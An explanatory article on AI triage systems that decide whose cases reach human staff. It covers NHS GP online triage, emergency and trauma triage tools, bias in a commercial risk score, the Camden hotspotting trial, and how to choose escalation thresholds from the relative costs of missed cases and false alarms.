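# AI systems that decide which people get scarce human attention

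## What a router does and where such systems are used

Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need help when the helpers cannot see everyone at once. Nurses do it in emergency departments, and receptionists do it by phone at general practices, where most people in England first reach the health service through a family doctor (GP). Software now does part of this work, using either fixed rules or models trained on past cases. A *router* is a system of either kind whose main output is whether and how soon a person's case reaches a human.

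Suppose a woman of 58 fills in her practice's online form at eight on a Monday morning. She writes that she has felt a tightness across her chest on the stairs since Saturday and thinks she pulled a muscle in the garden. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes how a tool that the National Health Service (NHS) is adding to its phone app handles such requests. The tool asks the patient questions, adapts the next ones to her answers, sometimes asks for a photo, and produces a summary to help a clinician set her priority. A clinician reviews the summary, and the practice then phones or texts her. She speaks to a doctor before lunch if her request is near the top of the list, but waits until next week for an appointment if it is near the bottom.

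### The basic measures

Her practice, let us say, receives 200 messages that day. Twenty of the senders need a clinician the same day and 180 can safely wait. The router gives each message a score from 0 to 100, and the practice chooses a *threshold*, the score above which a case goes to the duty doctors. Sending a case to a human, or moving it up the human's queue, is *escalation*. The duty doctors can handle 45 cases before the evening, and that number is the practice's *capacity*. With the threshold at 60, the day might turn out like this:

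| | Needs a clinician today | Can wait | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 18 | 27 (over-triage) | 45 |
| Not escalated | 2 (under-triage) | 153 | 155 |
| All | 20 | 180 | 200 |

*Under-triage* is giving a case less urgency than it needs, and *over-triage* is giving it more. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly urgent cases that the router escalates, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-urgent cases that it does not escalate, here 153 of 180, or 85%. Even at these rates, 27 of the day's 45 slots go to people who could have waited, because non-urgent messages outnumber urgent ones nine to one and the router escalates 15% of them.

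The practice could lower the threshold to 50. It might then catch 19 of the 20 urgent cases but also escalate 45 that could wait, making 64 cases for 45 slots. The practice would need another way to rank the people marked urgent, since 19 of the 64 would not get a slot.

The same table can be filled in with real figures. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of a Dutch smartphone app that uses a decision tree to advise users whether to call a doctor. Researchers compared the app's advice with a telephone nurse's for 126 users. The two agreed in 102 cases; the app gave too little urgency in 14 and too much in 10. Together with the reported sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 74%, these counts imply that the nurse wanted 88 of the 126 users to call, and that the app told 74 of those 88 to call.

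The study's under-triage rate is 11%, or 14 of all 126 users. Among the 88 people who needed a doctor, it is 16%. Comparing two routers therefore requires knowing which denominator each study used and what it counted as an error. A Canadian study in the same review counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm, and reported under-triage of 2%. A Finnish study, which judged a tool against nurses' assessments, reported 17.2%. The nurse's assessment in these comparisons is the *reference standard*, the judgement or later event used to decide whether a routing decision was right, though nurses also make mistakes.

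### How routing differs from diagnosis

A router can do its job with very little knowledge of disease. The woman's chest tightness might be angina or a clot in the lung, but the router doesn't have to distinguish between them as long as it sends both to the top of the queue. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about first contact with the health service in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, their protocol for evaluating such tools in the NHS. They write that triage at that stage is often less about diagnosing a condition than about identifying what the patient is asking for and directing the request to the right service.

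The larger difference is that a router's output is a place in a queue. Ten patients can all have correct diagnoses, but they cannot all be first. When the 45 slots are full, giving one to the woman with the tight chest moves somebody else to tomorrow. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, argues that any system with finite capacity has to sort, and that refusing to sort would just favour whoever came first or shouted loudest. If that is right, as seems very likely, the fair comparison for a router is always another way of ordering the same people.

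Over-triage can also harm other patients. Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111, the English advice line for urgent problems, runs on fixed algorithms that may send callers to a higher level of care when information is limited. That can be sensible for each caller, but the extra patients make services busier for everyone else who uses them.

Sorting requests can itself reduce the capacity available to meet them. Pulse Today (2026) reported complaints from GP leaders that staff now spend so much time going through online requests that practices can offer fewer face-to-face appointments. A router might save some of that time by producing good summaries, but it would take up more if it escalated many requests needlessly.

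A practice is more likely to notice over-triage than under-triage. A doctor who rings one of the 27 over-triaged patients will usually know within minutes that the call could have waited, but nobody rings the two under-triaged patients. If the woman is one of them, the practice learns of it only when she writes again or a hospital letter arrives, and she may well go to an emergency department on Tuesday without mentioning the form to anyone. Because the other 153 of the 155 people on the slow list were fine, the list looks successful to the practice. Hospitals can find such errors more easily because the patients who stay do get seen. That is how an audit of more than five million American emergency visits, which Basu describes, could establish that triage had ranked 3.3% of patients too low. An online form has no such check unless somebody adds one.

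### Four kinds of router

**Ordering people who have arrived.** Emergency departments have long used written scales to rank patients, such as the five-level Emergency Severity Index, common in the United States. AI models add to the nurse's assessment by combining vital signs, past records and the text of triage notes into an estimate of risk. For example, TriageGO, developed at Johns Hopkins University, suggests a level to the nurse, who makes the decision. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) projects that, per 10,000 emergency visits, such models might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations. These figures come from a scenario model with assumed thresholds and have not been measured in any hospital. This setting is more forgiving than the others because a patient ranked too low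 is still in the waiting room, where a nurse can notice if she gets worse.

**Screening requests.** Some routers screen requests from people who are not present, using only what they typed or said. Smart Triage, made by the company Rapid Health, sorts online requests to GP practices and offers appointment slots to those who need one. More than a million patients can reach it through the NHS App, according to the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. At Brondesbury Medical Centre in London, an experienced GP does the sorting instead, reading and routing every online form, and most patients have a booking link or a clear plan within an hour. Routine waits there fell from around two weeks to about three days, by the practice's own account in NHS England's *GPs managed record number of online requests in October* (2025). Anyone who claims that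 an AI router shortens waits should have to show that it does better than an arrangement like this one, not just better than the old 8 a.m. rush to phone the practice.

Child-abuse hotlines also screen requests. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score to weigh when deciding whether to open an investigation. Researchers have since tested a similar tool in a randomised trial. The caller is usually someone other than the child, such as a neighbour or teacher, so the child's place in the queue depends on what that person happened to notice.

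**Picking people for outreach.** Some routers choose from a list of people who haven't asked for help. American health systems and insurers use commercial risk scores to select patients for care-management programmes, in which nurses phone people with complicated illnesses and help them keep up with their treatment. Under-triage is least likely to draw complaints here, because a patient who isn't selected never asked for help and has no reason to suspect that the programme exists.

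**Chatbots that hand over to staff.** Since 2024, the payments company Klarna has used an AI assistant to handle customer-service conversations before they reach its staff. At every turn, such a chatbot has to decide whether to hand the conversation to a person. Unlike the other routers, it also provides the alternative to a human, because it answers customers itself. The operator saves money whenever a conversation ends without a member of staff, so it has a reason to set a high threshold for handing over. That threshold might only delay a customer in a refund dispute, but it could be lethal for someone having suicidal thoughts.

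Some products fit more than one of these groups. In NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the app's tool either directs the patient to a service, such as a pharmacy or self-care advice, or passes information to clinicians so that they can prioritise. In HTN's account, a clinician reviews the summary before the practice contacts the patient. The difference matters because if the tool can send someone to self-care before any clinician has looked, an under-triaged patient may never appear on a list that a human reads. Shaw and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that final decisions in AI-supported triage are still subject to human review and that fully automated triage is not yet widespread in the NHS.

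### The scale of use in England

Online consultation submissions to English general practices rose from 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, according to Alamoudi and colleagues. NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, June 2026* (2026) reports 9.8 million submissions in June 2026, of which 6.5 million were clinical and most of the rest administrative.

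Part of the rise comes from more complete data. The early figures covered only around three quarters of practices, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, April to December 2023* (2024). The rate per 1,000 registered patients at participating practices is a safer guide. It rose from 55.8 in November 2023 to 157.7 in June 2026, a factor of 2.8, while the raw count grew by a factor of 3.5. Both measures count forms, which routers are starting to handle, rather than decisions made by routers, since a form may go to a GP, a receptionist or a piece of software. Patients also still contact practices by phone, and practices took 31 million calls in October 2025.

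The NHS App plan would use a router for far more of these patients. In July 2026 NHS England announced that the tool would reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users of the app by April 2028. Patients would still be able to contact their practice in the older ways. NHS England based the plan on a trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%.

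That is weak evidence for a national service. Pulse Today's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand simply shifted from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. Phone queues would shorten if patients had moved to the app, even if the sickest were seen no sooner. Alamoudi and colleagues looked for prospective studies of AI triage with real patients in primary care, published up to November 2025, and found only four. All four tested rule-based tools or decision trees rather than machine-learning or generative systems. AI triage has been widely used despite this limited research, and not only in England. Alamoudi and colleagues note that in Rwanda, a national service called babyl used AI to help with triage in about 3.9 million consultations from 2019 to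 2023.

### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates some routers, though England is outside the EU. Annex III of the Act (European Union, 2024) lists as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set priorities among them, or to triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this broadly. They include software that only flags a waiting call as life-threatening, even though a human call-taker makes the decision, and a chatbot that assesses urgency in a mental-health crisis. They exclude software that only transcribes emergency calls or schedules appointments. A router for ordinary GP requests is harder to classify because it does more than schedule appointments but mostly handles problems that are not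 emergencies.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Triage software that qualifies as a medical device can instead come under the Act's rules for regulated products. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in such products.

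## Choosing what to predict: risk, need or benefit from help

The designers of the GP practice's router have to decide what its score measures. It could be a patient's *risk* (her chance of coming to harm if nobody contacts her), her *need* (how ill or badly off she is) or her *benefit* (how far a contact would lower her chance of harm). These three can rank the same patients in opposite orders, but they are easy to treat as one quantity because they are often correlated.

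Suppose a service has one slot left and two people waiting. Person A has a 40% chance of serious harm without contact and a 38% chance with it. For person B, the chances are 15% and 5%. Ranking by risk gives the slot to A, whose chance of harm falls by 2 percentage points, while ranking by benefit gives it to B, whose chance falls by 10. Over 1,000 such choices, ranking by risk prevents 20 harms on average and ranking by benefit prevents 100, with the same amount of staff work. A more accurate risk model would not close the gap, because the example already assumes that the risk estimates are exactly right.

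Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write the two rules in the notation of causal inference. Y(0) is a person's outcome without contact and Y(1) is the outcome with it, where 1 means harm and 0 means none. X is all the information the router has about the person. Risk is E[Y(0) | X], the average of Y(0) among people with the same X, so ranking by risk doesn't use Y(1). Benefit is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the average difference between the two outcomes among those people.

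Ranking people by risk is sometimes enough. If contact cut everybody's risk by a quarter, A would gain 10 percentage points and B fewer than 4, so A would come first under both rules. In an example that Liu and colleagues borrow, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a weather forecast, because the umbrella works whenever it rains and has no effect on the rain. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug would change. A same-day assessment for a suspected heart attack is probably close to the umbrella case, but a monthly phone call to somebody with six chronic illnesses may well not be.

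Past records also seldom show what happens without contact, because staff were already helping some of the people in them. If staff had contacted 80% of people like B, the records would show harm in 7% of them (80% of 5% plus 20% of 15%). A model trained on those records would score B at 7% instead of 15%, and B would drop down the list because contact had helped similar people in the past. Liu and colleagues find that training on pooled records like these is more common than modelling the past decisions explicitly.

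### Predicted cost as a measure of need

A service that ranks people by need still has to find a measure of need in its records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the commercial risk scores used by American care-management programmes. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The one studied uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict her total medical costs in the following year.

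The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 and compared them with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted costs as its makers intended. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The equivalent check on costs, one of several possible fairness measures, showed little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes,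 high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

The two findings are consistent because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' illness.

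They then estimated in two ways how far this changed who was selected. First, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it used patients' actual illness counts, which no router has in advance. Second, they trained three new models in the same way, changing only the *label*, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

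| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share of the selected group nearly doubles between the first row and the last, even though all three models predict all the outcomes tolerably well and a developer could defend any of the labels.

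Doctors' review corrected little of this. The patients who actually enrolled were 19.2% Black, against 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to change what the algorithm predicted from cost alone to a combination of health and cost. This change removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

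The new label measures need better, but it still doesn't measure benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues state that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. This assumption lets health systems treat a hard question about cause and effect as an ordinary prediction problem, but it can be false.

### The Camden trial

The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers in New Jersey built a famous programme on much the same assumption. It used daily hospital data to find patients who were admitted again and again, an approach known as "hotspotting". *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of the programme. To be eligible, a patient in hospital needed at least one other admission in the previous six months, two or more chronic conditions, and at least two further difficulties such as homelessness,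 a drug habit or lack of social support. Almost any ranking by risk or need would put people who met these criteria near the top. They made up less than 0.5% of the city's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

The trial randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. After discharge, a team of nurses, social workers and health workers visited the programme's patients at home, went with them to appointments, and helped them manage medicines and apply for benefits. The average patient received 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group had been readmitted to hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group. After adjustment, the readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in the programme group, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher.

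The programme's patients were 38 percentage points less likely to be admitted to hospital in the six months after they enrolled than in the six months before. Without a control group, the programme would have looked very successful, but the control group's admissions fell similarly. The fall in both groups is an example of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people selected at an extreme moment to be closer to their usual level later.

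The effect can be large. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 have a 60% chance of a hospital admission in any half-year and the other 900 have a 10% chance. In the first half-year, 60 of the 100 and 90 of the 900 are admitted. Those 150 people then join a programme that does nothing. In the next half-year, 36 of the 60 and 9 of the 90 are admitted, so the share with an admission falls from 100% to 30%.

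The choice of baseline matters just as much. When Finkelstein and colleagues compared the six months after enrolment with the period 12 to 18 months before it, the programme group's chance of admission had *risen* by 29 percentage points. Companies that sell digital health programmes still sometimes make the simple before-and-after comparison, according to *Digital health tools and point solutions*, which warns that it overstates their savings. The plan for the *Hotspotters Project*, a trial in the Netherlands, includes a waiting period of two to eight months before help starts, to show how far patients' use of care falls by itself.

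The Camden result is a strong reason not to infer benefit from need, but it has limits. The trial tested the help, not a rule for choosing patients, so it can't show that healthier patients would have gained more. It was also too small to detect modest effects or differences between subgroups, as the Camden Coalition has stressed. Delivery was patchy, with only 28% of patients getting both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven.

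Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the same data and found that greater participation was associated with fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days. This is weaker evidence than the main result because several of them work for the Coalition and the trial did not randomise how much patients took part. If the finding is right, a router that ranked by benefit would favour patients who are likely to engage. It might then pass over people with no phone or stable home, whom the Coalition's staff found hardest to reach quickly.

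### The triage score

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to account for both outcomes in the decision. They developed it for judges deciding whether to require cash bail, where the harm is a new arrest, but it can also be used to allocate the single slot.

The first step is to sort people by what would happen to them under each decision. Two decisions and two outcomes give four groups, which Imai and colleagues call safe (no harm either way), preventable (harm only without the intervention), backlash (harm only with it) and hopeless (harm either way). The second step is to assign each decision in each group a utility, a number for how good or bad the result is. Here a harm counts as −100 and a contact as −3 for the staff time it uses. The triage score is the set of probabilities that a person belongs to each group. The table gives these probabilities for A and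 B, assuming that contact never causes harm.

| Group | Utility without contact | Utility with contact | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | −3 | 60% | 85% |
| Preventable | −100 | −3 | 2% | 10% |
| Backlash | 0 | −103 | 0% | 0% |
| Hopeless | −100 | −103 | 38% | 5% |

The last step is to multiply each utility by its probability, add the results, and choose the decision with the higher total. For B, the total is −15 without contact and −8 with it, a gain of 7. For A, it is −40 without contact and −41 with it, so on these numbers the service shouldn't contact A even if the slot would otherwise go unused. A conventional risk score is the special case in which the designer gives preventable and hopeless cases the same utilities. A ranked first on that score because it counts hopeless risk, which makes up 38 of A's 40 points.

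Nobody sees both outcomes for the same person, so no data can be used to tell which group someone is in. Even a perfect trial would show only that 15% of people like B come to harm without contact and 5% with it. Those rates fit the table, where 10% are preventable and 5% are hopeless, but they would fit equally well if 15% were preventable, 5% were backlash and nobody was hopeless.

With the utilities above this makes no difference, because B's total with contact is −8 in both cases. These utilities are *additive*, meaning that each is a sum of one term per outcome, with no extra term for a particular combination of outcomes. If the service instead counts a harm caused by its own contact as three times as bad as one it failed to prevent, B's total with contact is still −8 in the first case but −18 in the second, which is worse than the −15 for leaving B alone. The right decision then depends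 on which of the two cases holds, and no trial can measure that. Imai and colleagues therefore require additive utilities, which rules out some versions of the old medical principle of doing no harm.

Besides additivity, the method needs *unconfoundedness* unless the decisions were randomised. This means that nothing missing from the data influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes. Imai and colleagues make a good case for this assumption for bail decisions in four Utah counties, because the judges worked from paper files and the researchers obtained the same material. It would be much harder to defend for a duty doctor who hears that a patient is short of breath and doesn't write it down. They also assume that a decision about one person doesn't affect another, which is a problem for a router with a fixed number of slots, where giving one person a slot can leave another without one.

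So far this is only a framework, and Imai and colleagues did not build a triage score for any service. They used it to test whether judges made better decisions with or without an existing risk score, and the answer depended on the utilities. The more heavily they penalized cash bail, the more often judges did better with the score, because judges without it were harsher. They also acknowledge that when there are only two possible decisions, additive utilities can always be rewritten in the standard form, which ignores what would have happened under the other decision. For a router that only chooses whether to escalate, the framework would therefore clarify the choice more than change it. It would be more useful for a router that chooses between an appointment today, one next week and self-care advice.

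### The case for ranking by risk

Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk. Suppose a service has records of 1,000 people like A. If it contacted none of them, it can estimate their risk at 40%, give or take about 3 percentage points. If it contacted a random half, it can estimate the benefit only to within about 6 points, which is three times the 2-point benefit. Records from before the service existed are often enough to estimate risk, but estimating benefit takes a trial or strong assumptions about why some people got help and others didn't.

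Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, measured how much this difficulty matters. They reanalysed five randomised trials, which tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, high-risk people gained somewhat more on average, but gains varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. When Sharma and Wilder let their model see part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate very good estimates of benefit, ranking by benefit clearly beat ranking by risk. With the information actually available in most of the trials, the estimates weren't good enough to rely on, so a service that switches to ranking by benefit with too little data may be ranking people by noise.

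The other argument for risk is moral. Many people hold that the worst-off have first claim on help, regardless of how much they would gain. Under the maximin rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the best arrangement is the one that leaves the worst-off person in the best position. Giving the slot to A lowers the highest risk in the pair from 40% to 38%, while giving it to B leaves it at 40%, so under maximin A should get it. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) applies this thinking to a large trial of intensive help for the "ultra-poor", in which the poorest seemed to gain least in lasting income. A funder might still choose to help them on humanitarian grounds.

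In the example, a service that weighs harms rather than applying maximin should give A the slot only if it counts a harm to A as more than five times as bad as the same harm to B. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, in a cash-transfer programme in Kenya, choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive". When Sharma and Wilder gave extra weight to high-risk people, choosing by benefit still usually did better if they could estimate benefit well. Neither finding refutes maximin, but few services would openly defend a rule that extreme.

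Liu and colleagues say that a service that helps the highest-risk people first should defend this on moral grounds and not present it as efficiency. They discuss an American programme that required job-seekers with the longest predicted unemployment to attend training. Black and colleagues evaluated the programme in 2003 and found that predicted unemployment was generally unrelated to how much people gained. Helping those job-seekers first can therefore still be defended on moral grounds, but not as efficient.

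For a GP practice sorting urgent messages, risk is probably the right thing to predict first, because prompt care for dangerous conditions usually works and the practice has no trial from which to estimate benefit. Predicting risk is harder to justify for an outreach programme, whose help is expensive and may do nothing for the people it ranks highest. Because the programme already has more candidates than places, it could allocate some places at random to find out whether the help works.

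## Setting the threshold when a missed case costs more than a false alarm

Once the practice's router predicts risk, somebody has to decide how much risk is enough to escalate a patient. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a case is urgent, C_miss the cost of leaving an urgent case in the slow queue, and C_false the cost of escalating a case that could have waited. Not escalating has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

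p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The practice should escalate a patient with a 3% risk, even though she is almost certainly fine. The harm from each error can be measured in pounds, hours or any other unit, because only the ratio matters.

The rule works only if the router's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose only 1% of the patients it scores at 2% turn out to be urgent. A practice with a 2% threshold is then escalating at a true risk of 1%, as though a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

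C_miss should include only the harm that escalation would have prevented, which was very little for person A in the previous section. A cost ratio taken from a service whose help works well will be too high for a service whose help does little.

### Two settings for the same router

Suppose a telephone advice line takes 10,000 calls in a month, 100 of them emergencies. Its managers can choose between two settings for the router.

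| | Setting one | Setting two |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Emergencies escalated | 95 | 80 |
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 20 |
| False escalations | 1,980 | 495 |
| All escalations | 2,075 | 575 |

Setting one catches 15 more emergencies than setting two but causes 1,485 more false escalations, or 99 for each extra emergency caught. It is better only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, setting one's errors are equivalent to 2,230 false alarms (5 × 50 + 1,980) and setting two's to 1,495 (20 × 50 + 495).

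The break-even ratio is so high because there are 99 other callers for every emergency. If 500 of the 10,000 callers had emergencies, the break-even ratio would be 19.

Now suppose the line's staff can take 600 escalations for the month. Setting two fits, with 25 slots to spare, but setting one produces 2,075 escalations. If staff took those in order of arrival, they would reach only about 27 of the 95 emergencies among them. Although setting one has the higher sensitivity, staff using it would reach about a third as many emergencies as they would with setting two.

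Managers can still use the cost ratio to judge whether more staff would be worth paying for. Moving to setting one would take 1,500 more slots, or 100 for each extra emergency caught. Managers who think a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms have a good argument for hiring, but they should run setting two until the new staff arrive.

### Where cost ratios come from

Trauma care has long had published targets for both missed cases (under-triage) and false alarms (over-triage). Paramedics must decide whether to take an injured person to the nearest hospital or to a major trauma centre, which has specialist teams but may be further away. Gianola, Castellini and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma*, trace the targets of the American College of Surgeons. In 2006 the College accepted over-triage of 25% to 50% to keep under-triage below 5%. In 2014 it narrowed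 the over-triage range to 25% to 35% and kept the under-triage target at 5%. The College's 2006 document justified the targets by saying "it was generally agreed", so they were based on professional consensus rather than calculation.

Hospitals can also meet such a target by using a misleading denominator. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, a Swedish study of the criteria for calling out a full trauma team, reports under-triage of 4.8% under the old criteria. This is the share of patients with severe injuries among the 1,037 who did not get the full team. Of the 93 patients with severe injuries, 50 did not get the full team, so the criteria missed more than half of the people they were meant to find.

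A health service can instead derive the ratio from what it will pay for health. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, modelled nine possible tools for England. They assumed that seriously injured patients treated only at a local hospital had a 25% higher risk of dying within 30 days than those treated at a trauma centre. English decision-makers usually pay up to £20,000, and sometimes £30,000, for a quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health). At the lower price, the best choice was a tool with a sensitivity of 28.4% and a specificity of 88.6%. Near the upper price, it was a tool with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 62.8%.

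With 9.1% of patients seriously injured, as in the model, moving from the first of those tools to the second sends about 4 more patients to a trauma centre needlessly for each extra serious injury it catches. The next tool up, with a sensitivity of 90.4%, needlessly sends about 15 more for each extra catch, which was not cost-effective in the model at £30,000 per year of healthy life. Going from there to 94.8%, roughly the American target, would needlessly send about 90 more for each extra catch. The American target therefore implies accepting far more needless transfers per extra catch than English health spending does, at least with tools of this quality.

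The English result does not settle the matter, because it was sensitive to the cost of trauma-centre admissions and to whether patients with moderate injuries also benefit from going there. If they do, many of the trips counted as needless were worth making.

Another method is for a manager to ask experts, such as the duty doctors, how many needless calls they would make to avoid missing one heart attack. An answer of 50 gives the 2% threshold, and an answer of 4 gives 20%. Doctors may well disagree, and the same doctor may answer differently after a bad week. In *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested three new tools developed through expert consensus. One favoured sensitivity, one favoured specificity and one balanced the two, which left the choice of ratio to whoever adopted them.

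*‘Endless variation on a theme’*, an analysis of British and international trauma tools, found that none had an explicitly defined target for the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Older tools tended to favour sensitivity and newer ones specificity. Several British ambulance services, including London's, revised their tools during the Covid-19 pandemic to stop trauma centres being overwhelmed, and kept the revised versions after it eased.

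Where nobody has stated a ratio, past practice can reveal a rough one. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* examines three years of trauma-team alarms at a Swiss hospital. Under one criterion, the hospital called the team for every occupant of a car or truck in an accident. Dropping it would have avoided 257 false alarms and missed 8 more severe injuries, or 32 false alarms per miss. Under another, the hospital called the team for patients with even slightly reduced consciousness. Restricting it to patients in or near a coma would have avoided 28 false alarms and missed 9 more severe injuries, or about 3 per miss.

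A hospital that keeps both criteria is acting as though a miss is worse than 32 false alarms. If its doctors think a miss is only as bad as 10, they should drop the first criterion and keep the second. But practice is a poor guide to what people value if they don't follow their own rules. At the Swiss hospital, under-triage was 20%, but it would have been 4.6% if staff had applied the criteria correctly.

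### Comparing routers over a range of ratios

Since people will disagree about the ratio, it helps to know whether the disagreement matters. *Net benefit* is a score for a router at a given ratio. It counts the urgent cases caught and subtracts the false alarms, after dividing the false alarms by the number that one miss is worth. Fuller and colleagues write it as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × odds at the threshold,

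where prevalence is the share of cases that are urgent. The odds at a threshold of 1/51 are 1 to 50, so each false alarm counts as a fiftieth of a catch. For the advice line, setting two scores 80 − 495/50, or about 70 per 10,000 calls. This is as good as catching 70 emergencies with no false alarms. The table repeats the sum for other ratios and adds the option of escalating everybody. Escalating nobody always scores zero.

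| False alarms that one miss is worth | Setting one | Setting two | Escalate everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −301 | −19 | −1,880 |
| 50 | 55 | 70 | −98 |
| 99 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 200 | 85 | 78 | 51 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 80 | 95 |

A *decision-curve analysis* plots these scores over a range of thresholds. If one doctor thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and another thinks 80, they don't need to agree on a figure, because setting two scores best at both figures and everywhere between. If the second doctor says 150, the choice of setting depends on whose figure they use. At a ratio of 5, neither setting is worth using. At 2,000, the line would do slightly better to put every caller through to a human, if it had enough staff.

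Fuller and colleagues used this approach on 22 trauma tools, with data from four English regions where 3.1% of the injured patients had major trauma. Only four tools were ever the best option, and three of them were the new ones. The accuracy figures imply that the specific tool (sensitivity 37%, specificity 95%) is best if a miss is as bad as roughly 5 to 12 false alarms. The balanced tool (58% and 87%) is best from about 12 to 25, and the sensitive tool (72% and 76%) from about 25 to 85. Above that, treating every injured patient as a major trauma case would score higher than any of them. No tool came close to the American target of 95% sensitivity with 65% to 75% specificity. The study applied the tools to ambulance records, so it leaves out paramedics' judgement at the scene.

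Studies of AI triage more often report the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). The ROC curve plots a router's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies of AI models that predict critical illness in adult emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.874. Conventional triage scored 0.065 to 0.120 lower in the same studies.

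That is good evidence that the models rank patients better, but it isn't enough to decide which router to use or where to set its threshold. Suppose the advice line's two settings were separate products, each giving only a yes or a no. The AUC of such a product is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.875 for both. A buyer comparing AUCs would rate them equal, although one needs 1,500 more slots a month and the other misses four times as many emergencies.

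The AUC also doesn't measure calibration. Halving every risk estimate leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a true risk of 3% now scores 1.5% and falls below the 2% threshold. Ashour and colleagues found that studies gave incomplete reports of calibration and of performance at specific thresholds. They assessed the risk of bias in 14 prediction-model studies and rated it low in only one.

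### Over-triage as harmless caution

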